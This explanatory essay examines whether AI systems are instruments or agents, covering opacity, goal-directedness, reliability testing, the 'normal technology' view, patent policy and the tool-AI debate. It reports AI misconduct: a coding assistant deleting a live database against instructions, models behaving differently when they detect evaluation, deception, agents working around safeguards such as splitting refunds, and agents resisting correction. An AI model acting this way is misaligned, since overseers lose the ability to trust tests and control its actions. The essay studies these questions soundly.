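# Is AI just another tool? Where the comparison with scientific instruments and software holds and where it fails

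## What it means to treat an AI system as an instrument

Engineers, officials and philosophers often describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems as tools, like laboratory instruments, calculators and office software. If they are right, the people who build and use an AI system are responsible for its errors, and the checks engineers already apply to other products are enough to control it. Critics reply that some AI systems differ from earlier tools in ways that make those checks inadequate, or that mean nobody can fairly be held responsible when something goes wrong.

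A hospital thermometer reads a degree too low, and a nurse sends a feverish patient home. A spreadsheet formula counts one source of income twice, and a town council approves spending it cannot afford. An airline's website chatbot gives a traveller the wrong visa rules, and the traveller misses the trip. In each case, one can ask who should have caught the error and who is responsible for it.

Both questions are fairly easy to answer for the thermometer. The hospital should have checked it against a reference, and if it did so on schedule and the fault lay in manufacture, the maker pays. With the spreadsheet, a colleague could have clicked on the cell and read the formula. The questions are harder for the chatbot because the traveller had no formula to read, the airline did not write the rule that produced the answer, and the firm that built the underlying model cannot identify a faulty line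 of code, since there isn't one.

The question of who should have caught the error concerns *oversight*, which is the inspection, testing, monitoring and correction of a system by people who can stop or change it. The question of who answers for the error concerns *responsibility*, which means having to explain an outcome, bear blame for it or pay for it. Those burdens can fall on different people. An engineer may explain the fault, a manager who skipped a check may deserve the blame, and an insurer may pay. Deciding who is responsible also doesn't settle who provides oversight, or whether anyone does. A law could make the seller pay for every mistake a chatbot makes, even if nobody had a way to find the mistakes before they did harm.

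Several groups also share oversight of an AI system. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) describes a rescue robot that a police officer steers through a suspected bomb laboratory. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to its AI components, and the officer cannot see how well any of them did their work. The developers, the officer, independent certifiers and the public all have an interest in whether the robot functions properly, but they start from very different knowledge. If the screen shows the label "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may have no doubt that the robot faces a door, while someone who knows the system's limits would look again.

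### Instruments, written programs and trained networks

An *instrument* is a device or program that people use to measure, calculate or act, and whose output they rely on without redoing the work. The last condition matters most. People who multiply two ten-digit numbers on a calculator don't repeat the multiplication by hand, because that would make the calculator unnecessary.

*Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) uses the word "instrument" broadly, applying it to telescopes and thermometers but also to statistical techniques, computer simulations and even randomised trials, since scientists rely on all of these to learn things they did not already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) likewise reports that some philosophers now class simulations as scientific instruments, but it distinguishes simulations from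 machine learning. Scientists mostly run simulations where established theory already describes the causal connections, and they often turn to machine learning where they do not know those connections or where none exist.

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, sets out the classical picture of measurement in order to question it. In this picture, an instrument applies a fixed rule to convert what it detects into the number it displays. Its makers specify the rule in advance, justify it by physics and calibrate the device against known standards. The scientist remains responsible for interpreting the number and for what follows from it. A spreadsheet fits this picture well enough if arithmetic replaces physics, because a person wrote each formula and another person can read it.

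A neural network is built differently. Suppose a hospital wants software that flags suspicious moles. A programmer could try to write rules about colour and border. To build a network instead, engineers collect photographs that doctors have labelled and set up a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its first answers are useless. A training procedure compares each answer with the doctor's label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, most answers on the training photographs are right, and the engineers test the network on labelled photographs they had held back. Nobody writes the finished rule, which consists of the final weights. Anyone with the file can read these as numbers, but, as Duede observes, researchers generally cannot interpret them as a line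 of reasoning about the subject matter.

Chatbots run on large language models, which are networks that engineers train on great quantities of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to respond usefully to requests. An *AI agent* is a model of this sort that takes many steps with the help of software tools. The International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the record of a joint testing exercise by several governments, describes agents as systems that can plan a course of action, use tools and carry out tasks. In a typical arrangement the model produces a command, such as a web search or an instruction to run a program. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the text in front of the model, which then produces the next command, and so on until the task is finished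 or somebody stops it. An error can therefore be a deleted file or a mistaken payment as well as a false sentence. (Lawyers use "agent" in another sense, for a person or firm to whom someone else has delegated a function.)

### Opacity, goal-directedness and adaptivity

Those who think the comparison with instruments breaks down usually appeal to one or more of three properties.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys defines a process as epistemically *opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning all the steps that matter to whether its output is right. Opacity therefore depends on the person. A spreadsheet can be opaque to the councillor who reads its bottom line but clear to the accountant who built it, and the councillor can resolve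 this by asking. Humphreys calls opacity *essential* when a person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. He argues that most computer simulations are already essentially opaque, because they involve too many calculations, done too fast, for any human or group of humans to follow.

Opacity predates neural networks, and it alone does not disqualify something as an instrument. Humphreys notes that philosophers of science have long disputed whether the user of an instrument needs to know what happens between input and output. Trained networks add a different gap in understanding. A scientist who cannot follow every step of a simulation can still state the equations and the method of solving them, but the engineer who trained the mole detector can state only the training method, not the rule the network learned.

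*Goal-directedness* is the tendency of a system to choose whatever actions bring about some outcome, and to change them when circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their way of acting if their actions affected the world differently. This excludes lucky accidents, such as the paper's example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit, however, would set another price if it learned that its customers had changed.

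An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater it controls with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent. Similarly, they say that for many trained systems, the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally is not once its weights stop changing. An AI agent built on a language model complicates this, because it receives the result of each step and can change course during a task without any change to its weights.

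Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better one can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the highest possible score for a single two-way choice. One that goes to the cheese four times in five scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores zero.

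*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also puts agency on a spectrum but leaves thermostats off it, since they cannot adapt when the effects of their actions change. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system has agency always depends on prior choices by the observer. A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if that were its goal, so something other than its behaviour has to rule that description out as trivial. They may well be right, but this matters little for oversight, because an overseer wants to know whether a system will try another route to an outcome when one is blocked. A thermostat will not look for a second heater, but an AI agent that cannot open a file may try a different program or another copy of the file.

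*Adaptivity* is change in a system's behaviour after people built or tested it, through further training, updates, memory or context. Whether a system has adapted also depends on the point of comparison. Abel and colleagues note that a rule that always gives the same response to the same input looks adaptive if one counts every change of output, and fixed if one looks at the rule. For oversight, the natural comparison is with the system as its testers saw it. By that standard, a spreadsheet that shows a new total for new figures has not adapted. Neither has a mole detector whose weights stay frozen, although its rule came from data; when Žliobaitė writes of measurement instruments that learn, "learn" refers mainly to where the rule comes from. A chatbot has adapted if its maker replaced the model overnight, or if it stores notes on a customer and gives different advice next month because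 of them.

### How a test supports reliance

People who cannot inspect a system, or do not want to, can still test it. If they run it *n* times and see no failure, they would be wrong to estimate the failure rate as zero divided by *n*, which is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the standard warning to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that a record without adverse events does not show an absence of risk.

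The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the chance of failure on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now find the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore

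*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A thousand trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such runs would have no failures. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no deaths or complications.

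Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to AI safety tests in which evaluators send a model harmful requests and count the harmful replies. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 requests, the size of one widely cited test set, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 2,995 requests with no harmful replies, and each further tenfold reduction requires ten times as many. A model that fails once in a thousand requests would still pass the 520-request test 59% of the time. Whether a bound of 0.3% is good enough depends on the use. A service that answers a million questions a day could stay within that bound and still fail up to 3,000 times daily.

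It is also easy to overstate how independent the requests are. Testers often write families of requests by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one request will tend to refuse others in the same family. In one of Kaur's illustrations, each family has ten requests and the correlation between answers within a family is 0.1. A thousand requests then carry roughly as much information as 526 independent ones, which nearly doubles the bound.

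Even with independent trials, the figure of 3/*n* is a fact about the test. To treat it as a fact about later use, one has to assume three more things:

1. The trials resemble later use.
2. The system does not behave differently because someone is testing it.
3. The system stays the same afterwards.

Without some link between test and use, a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in practice, because every failure might lie among inputs the testers rarely tried. Kaur compared two common test sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users and found that the test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The designers of the test sets meant to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users, and the comparison doesn't show how well they did that. Neural networks call for further caution because,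 according to Duede, training often yields many models that score equally well on held-back data but behave very differently in use.

Inspecting an instrument's design helps people predict how it will behave in cases they haven't tested. A technician who checks a mercury thermometer at a few temperatures can trust it at those in between, because mercury expands in a regular way. An auditor who has read a formula knows what it will do with figures that nobody has entered yet. When the process is opaque, people have to find other grounds for such predictions or do without them.

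An instrument normally meets the other two assumptions without special effort. A thermometer expands the same way in a calibration laboratory as on a ward, and a spreadsheet formula gives the same result whether or not it is being audited. Instruments do wear and drift, but mostly in ways their makers understand and can correct with regular recalibration, and a formula stays the same until someone edits it. AI systems can violate both assumptions. A system that adapts is, by definition, no longer the one the testers saw. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release announcing an international scientific review, reports that some models can now distinguish evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. If such a model is also goal-directed, it may behave well in a test only as a means to some other outcome.

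### Three views

The *tool view* is that AI systems are instruments, and that people should govern them and take responsibility for them as they do for other engineered products. The *agent view* is that some AI systems pursue goals, so overseeing them is more like overseeing an agent than maintaining a device. Duede and other defenders of the *third-category view* hold that reliance on AI can't be justified in the same way as reliance on instruments or reliance on experts.

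## The case for treating AI as an engineering tool

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, is the fullest recent statement of the tool view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and reject treating it as something like a separate species. They still expect it to transform the economy, though over decades, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They intend the phrase "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it.

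Narayanan and Kapoor's descriptive claim is that AI enters serious work much as other software does, slowly and with recognisable faults. One of their examples is a program from Epic, a maker of hospital records software, that predicts which patients have sepsis. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly relying on diagnoses doctors had already made. An engineer would recognise this as a data error and know how to fix it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such errors are hard to catch in complex models and that auditing methods are not yet good enough, which they think is a major reason organisations hesitate to use these models for consequential decisions. They surveyed about 50 applications that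 predict people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on a distinction between capability and power, and they define power as the ability to change one's environment. They say that people who fear superintelligent AI assume very capable systems will gain great power, and so concentrate on making the systems' aims safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep growing, but they propose to intervene earlier, by preventing the systems from gaining that power. They leave military AI out of the argument.

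*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, restates the thesis. It argues that AI does good or harm when people deploy it. Many decisions lie between a new capability and its deployment, so individuals, firms and governments have many chances to shape the result. Many limits on what an AI system can do also lie outside the system, such as a bank's refusal to open an account for an AI agent, and the guide argues that a system cannot remove those limits by improving its own design. A footnote acknowledges that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

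### Control by ordinary means

Debates about controlling AI often focus on alignment, which means training a model to act as its developers and users intend, and on having a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor see limited use for either. In their view, alignment leaves safety decisions to the system itself, while a person who must approve everything soon starts approving actions without checking them, or the firm loses business to a less careful rival. They prefer a range of controls that engineers already use in other fields.

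Suppose an airline wants an AI agent to handle refunds. Before launch and every few months afterward, auditors run it on old requests and compare its decisions with the correct ones. The airline applies the principle of *least privilege*, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. The agent can read bookings and issue refunds up to a fixed amount, but it cannot change anything else in the database. Monitoring software alerts staff to unusual refund patterns, and a circuit breaker halts all refunds if the hourly total passes a threshold. If the agent malfunctions, a fail-safe sends every request to a queue for staff. The airline also holds each payment for a day so that staff can reverse it. Engineers can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, on the short piece of code that enforces the refund limit.

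These controls work even if nobody knows why the model approved a particular refund. The tool view's main answer to opacity is that engineers can inspect the controls, such as the limit on the agent's spending, even when they can't inspect its reasoning.

The same approach applies to deliberate misuse. A persuasive email can be used to market shoes or steal passwords, and a model asked to write one has no information about which the sender plans to do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the main defence in email filters, browsers and staff training, as security engineers did when people wrote all the fraudulent emails.

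Some of these controls, however, come from managing people. Firms use access controls to keep their own employees out of confidential files, and they filter email to stop human fraudsters. The controls can therefore be useful whether an AI system is more like a device or more like an employee. This helps the practical case, because an airline can install them without first settling that philosophical question. For the same reason, their success would be weak evidence that the system is merely a tool.

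Narayanan and Kapoor consider systems that act against their developers' intentions. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. A system might instead behave well in trials and badly later, and they note that some leading models have already shown a degree of deception. They call this "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception and keep the external defences in place. The paperclip argument works only for faults that appear in early trials, so developers would have to rely on these other defences against a system that can recognise a trial.

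Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on incentives. Narayanan told the publisher O'Reilly that well-understood market and regulatory measures can deal with safety. Their essay's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and the essay itself includes a counterexample. Social media firms competed to build more compelling feeds, and neither markets nor regulators restrained them much. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is partly because harm from cars is easier to trace. Investigators can usually tell whether a car caused a crash, but researchers still argue about how feeds affect their readers. If that is right, ordinary incentives will work for some uses of AI and fail for others.

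### The 2026 follow-up

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) questioned the safety half of the argument, asking whether AI really is normal. He agreed that its effects on jobs had been slow, but he thought its dangerous abilities, which can surprise even its developers, set it apart from earlier technologies and could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

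Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute. They point out that the original essay made separate arguments about jobs and misuse. Slow adoption explains why AI will change the economy gradually, but it doesn't protect against criminals, because an attacker does not need to reorganise a company before using a new model. Safety from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

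They don't expect a smooth transition. They concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but they oppose lasting restrictions. They argue that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would gain little time and governments would have to keep tightening them. They would rather put the effort into finding security holes in hospitals and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

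Resilience of this kind needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government has a poor record on all of these. So their version of the tool view is that ordinary kinds of checks would be enough if governments and firms built them, not that existing checks are enough.

### AI as an instrument in patent law

In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office adopted a policy that describes AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors". The policy, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, likens them to laboratory equipment, computer software and research databases.

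This replaced guidance from February 2024, which had applied the *Pannu* factors, a test for joint inventors, to inventions made with AI. Under that test, each supposed inventor must have contributed significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice. The contribution must also be significant in quality relative to the whole invention and go beyond explaining what the field already knew.

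The office withdrew this approach because the test is meant for deciding which of several people deserve credit. A federal appeals court had already held that only a human can be an inventor, so the office reasoned that when one person works with an AI system, that person is the only possible inventor and the AI is a tool. An examiner asks only whether the person conceived the invention, meaning that their idea of it was definite and complete enough for someone with ordinary skill to make it without extensive research. The *Pannu* factors still apply when several people work together, with or without AI.

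The USPTO accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas", which a microscope cannot do. Its conclusion would hold however inventive the systems became, because it depends on their not being persons. The guidance does not settle who, if anyone, is the inventor when a chemist asks for a new drug and the system returns a complete, working molecule. A general goal or a research plan does not count as conception, so the chemist may not have conceived anything, in which case the invention has no inventor.

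### Keeping the blame on people

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has long defended the tool view on moral grounds. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, a 2010 chapter, she argued that people design and own robots and decide, directly or indirectly, what the robots do, so treating a robot as a person or a peer misplaces responsibility that belongs to people. In 2017, when the European Parliament was considering a legal status for advanced robots, she and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that a firm could use a robot with legal personality to avoid liability, much as some owners use a shell company, and leave an injured person with nobody to sue who could pay damages.

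Blame and liability are useful because people change their conduct to avoid them and have money to compensate victims. Neither is true of a chatbot, so nobody bears the share of the blame assigned to it. A manufacturer who expects to escape that share has less reason to make the product safe.

This is a good reason not to hold machines responsible, but it doesn't show that they lack goals. A dog pursues goals, and its owner is still responsible if it bites someone. Someone could accept the agent view of how AI systems behave and still agree with Bryson about who should be responsible for them. Calling a product a tool doesn't identify the responsible person either, since its maker can blame the user for misusing it. Early cars were clearly machines, but Narayanan and Kapoor mention that in the first decades of motoring people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

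### Measuring reliability

If AI systems are engineered products, we should be able to state how reliable they are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) begins with failures in real use. In one, an AI assistant on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. Evaluators usually report the share of tasks an agent completes. That figure is the same for an agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks and one that fails a random tenth, and a formatting slip lowers it as much as a deleted file does.

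The group derived four dimensions of reliability from how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first set had 165 tasks that required web browsing and work with files. The second simulated an airline's customer service. It originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24, so the group used the remaining 26.

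| Dimension | Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result on the same task? | Five runs of every task | Low for all models; smaller models often matched or beat larger ones |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, simulated tool failures | Most models coped with technical faults; many still stumbled over rewording |
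| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | The agent rated its own confidence after each task | Confidence matched average success better in recent models, but did not reliably pick out the failures |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | A language model checked each run against a list of rules | Fewer violations in the newest models; in customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the commonest |

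The score for consistency shows how far reliability can come apart from success. If an agent completes a task on a fraction *p* of its runs, its score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails on all five, because in both cases the user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds on four runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds on three scores 0.04. The group then averages the scores over all tasks.

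Predictability also has two parts: calibration and what the researchers call discrimination, the ability to report higher confidence in correct results than in incorrect ones. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help users decide which results to check. On the browsing tasks, discrimination had not improved noticeably, and in some of the newest models it had got worse.

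Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%. The score, which combines the other dimensions, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and close to zero on the browsing tasks.

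These figures come from two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, and other set-ups might give different profiles. The tests are also small compared with what aviation would require. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test alone would need about three billion hours without a failure to support that figure. Running 165 tasks five times gives 825 runs. Even if those runs were independent and all succeeded, they would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 0.4%. Engineers in fields like aviation also model the ways in which a design can fail, as US regulators have done for thousands of possible failures in nuclear reactors. Reaching aviation's standards would take knowledge of how the agent works as well as more testing.

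Google researchers found a similar gap between ability and reliability on much easier questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a family counted only if the model answered every variant correctly on all four runs.

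Some of that drop would occur even if errors were random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure of 86% is well above this, which suggests that the errors cluster on particular questions. That helps engineers, because users can avoid a known weak spot such as visual perception, which Kelly and colleagues found was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers built the families from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so 86% is not an estimate of how models do on easy questions in general.

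Many AI systems are still poor instruments for many jobs, as a calculator that was right only 97% of the time would be. This is consistent with the tool view, since a bad tool is still a tool. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on its use. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but it is unacceptable where nobody does. They also concede that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share, which their measures would not detect.

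### Description or recommendation?

Someone could accept most of this and still object that the tool view tells people how they should treat AI without showing what AI is. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a version of this objection. Narayanan had described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI systems. Such systems would seem to think roughly as generally and flexibly as people do, so "normal technology" is a strange name for them.

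In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They mean that "we should treat AI like we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies". They add that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have signalled their disagreement with people who think AI is exceptional. But they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and they say its core is a causal account of how AI comes to affect society.

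The reply works better for responsibility than for oversight. A legislature can make the airline pay for whatever its refund agent does, and Bryson's argument gives a reason to do so, whether or not the agent has goals. But the limit on refunds protects the airline only if the agent has no other route to the money, and an audit is informative only if the agent behaves the same way in service as it did during the audit. Treating the agent as a tool does not make either condition true. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that engineers can meet such conditions, writing in the guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their recommendation depends on this factual claim about AI systems.

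## The case for treating AI as an agent

According to the agent view, anyone who restricts an AI agent now has to consider that it may look for a way around the restriction, as a manager does when setting rules for an employee with a sales target. An engineer who fits a lock to a valve doesn't have this problem. Developers train AI agents to complete tasks, the training favours whatever completes them, and an agent that can replan after a failed step can also replan when a safeguard blocks it. For example, if an airline's AI agent cannot issue a refund above the limit, it might issue two smaller ones. The argument doesn't assume that the agent is conscious or malicious, or that its makers wanted this behaviour.

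Treating AI as an agent would require overseers to consider how a system might respond to a safeguard as well as whether the safeguard works. A firm that deploys a system knowing it looks for ways around safeguards would also have a weaker excuse when the system finds one, even if nobody could have predicted which.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on or controlling more of its surroundings, help an agent achieve almost any final goal. A capable enough agent could therefore have a reason to resist correction even if its assigned task was harmless. The obvious answer is to build systems with no goals of their own and leave the acting to people.

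### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both would calculate which action best achieves some result, but an agent would then carry out the action, while a tool would show the user the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. His example of a tool, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It displays a good route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought much more advanced AI could work in the same way.

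Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that the display step is harder than it sounds. A map can show a route at a glance, but if a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users may be unable to check the claim, so somebody has to specify what counts as a good explanation. If the system selects the explanation that leaves users with the most accurate predictions, it could tell a patient that death is certain, the patient could give up treatment, and the prediction would come true. If it instead selects explanations by how well things turn out for the user, it may get better results by misleading them. In both cases the system acts on the world by choosing a message for its effect on a person. Yudkowsky accepted that a system limited to giving advice might be the best design, but he thought it would need much the same safety research as an agent.

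He also disputed that software naturally takes the form of advice. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without a decision by the driver, and trading programs place orders far too quickly for anyone to approve them.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the danger comes from the search for a solution. Ordinary programs are fairly safe partly because programmers work out the method themselves, but a program that searches for a method may find one that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody imagined. In one experiment he cited, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search found a circuit that worked as a radio and picked up the signal from nearby computers. A person who reads a proposed plan before carrying it out can reject one like this, but only if they understand it. Bostrom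 added that a sophisticated program might also plan its own search, and could then start to behave like an agent before it had found an answer.

The writer Gwern Branwen made the most developed case against tool AI in a 2016 essay. A system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read the advice and act on it, which takes time and money and makes the system useless for some jobs. Users and firms will therefore tend to choose systems that act, and a developer who refuses to build them will lose customers to one who does. This part of the argument is about markets, so a law could in principle change the outcome.

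The last step in Gwern's argument is that no program can examine every possibility, so something has to determine which ones it examines. Even a route planner leaves most routes unexamined. A system can become more accurate by learning to make such choices well, such as which photographs doctors should label next, when to stop calculating, or which database to consult. These decisions have consequences, and the training methods that teach a system to act in the world can also teach it to make them. Gwern concluded that agents would be better than tools even at answering questions.

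This last step proves less than the first two. A chess program that chooses which line of play to examine next isn't trying to change anything outside its own calculation. The distinction between choosing what to compute and acting on the world is less clear when the available actions include running code, searching the web or writing to people, since these both gather information and affect the world.

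The history of language models partly supports both sides. Models first gained general ability by predicting text, without needing to act, which fits Karnofsky's picture better than many of his critics would have expected. But developers soon connected the models to software tools, and Bengio and colleagues report that the leading companies now focus on general-purpose agents, as Gwern had predicted on the grounds that agents are more useful.

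### A test for agency

Applying the agent view requires a way to tell which systems are agents. Kenton and colleagues propose counting a system as an agent if it would have adopted a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, had its actions affected the world differently.

In their worked example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

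0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four. Either change reverses the two figures. If the mouse learns of the change over repeated trials and starts heading left, it passes the test.

A further experiment can identify the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, a mouse that wanted only cheese would stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position had mattered only as a way to get the cheese.

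A thermostat, as the first section explained, fails this test unless one counts its designers as part of the system. A spreadsheet formula fails in the same way. It adds up the same cells whether the council uses the total to set taxes or ignores it, though its author might have written a different formula for another purpose. A spreadsheet's built-in optimiser is a less clear case, because it responds to changed consequences, but only those written in the sheet. If a user asks it for the price that maximises profit and then changes the formula linking price to sales, it will return a different price.

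Whether a chess engine counts as an agent depends on its design. Some programs search through possible sequences of moves, while some neural networks propose a move at once. An opponent might find the two equally strong and describe both as trying to win. But if somebody changes how the knight moves and enters the new rule, the searching program will adapt immediately, while the network will need retraining. Neither takes account of consequences off the board, so both would still play to win even if every win drove away one of their owner's customers.

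A language-model agent goes further, because it can receive information in words about almost any consequence of its actions. If it reads in its instructions that the "archive" command now deletes files permanently, it can choose another command. It may also discover the change from an error message. Kenton and colleagues' conclusion that trained policies generally aren't agents therefore applies much better to a network with fixed responses to a narrow set of inputs than to these systems.

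The result is still hard to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues found that many AI agents perform worse when only the wording of their instructions changes, so an agent that behaves differently after being told about a changed command might be reacting to the new wording rather than the news. The mathematical results in *Discovering Agents* assume that agents choose optimally and never switch policies without a reason, but language models often switch without one. A fair experiment would compare many descriptions of the changed command with an equal number of rewordings that don't change what it does. An agent could also pass the test for file commands and fail it for refunds, so a single verdict on the whole system might mislead its overseers.

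Another difficulty is deciding what to include in the system. Kenton and colleagues show this with a thermometer. If the modeller includes the designer's blueprint, their method identifies the blueprint as a decision made to get correct readings; otherwise, it identifies the thermometer itself as the decision. The method also wrongly merges a person and a robot into one agent when they share a goal, which is a problem for anyone applying it to AI assistants.

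When a network is fixed, the adapting belongs mostly to its training rather than to the system itself, but the product can still be harmful. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposed recommender system that selects articles to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Its designers hoped that using predicted clicks instead of actual ones would remove any incentive to manipulate people. But if developers build the model from past users' behaviour, it will reflect how recommendations changed those users' opinions and later clicks. If recommendations had changed opinions differently, the system would have learned to recommend different articles. Its influence on opinion is therefore goal-directed under the test, although nobody chose that goal and the finished recommender may never change. An auditor who examined only the finished product could miss this, so oversight has to include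 the training data and the objective.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a rival account, most fully in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. One can use physics, assume that it will work as designed, or take the *intentional stance*. Taking this stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Few people could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a good player can often do so by assuming that it wants to win and looking for the best move.

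For Dennett, a computer's having goals consists in the fact that treating it as if it had them reliably yields predictions that would otherwise be hard to get. There is no further fact about whether it "really" has goals. This standard excludes a lectern, because saying that it wants to stay exactly where it is adds nothing to what we could already predict about it. A thermostat barely qualifies, because it has very few beliefs or desires.

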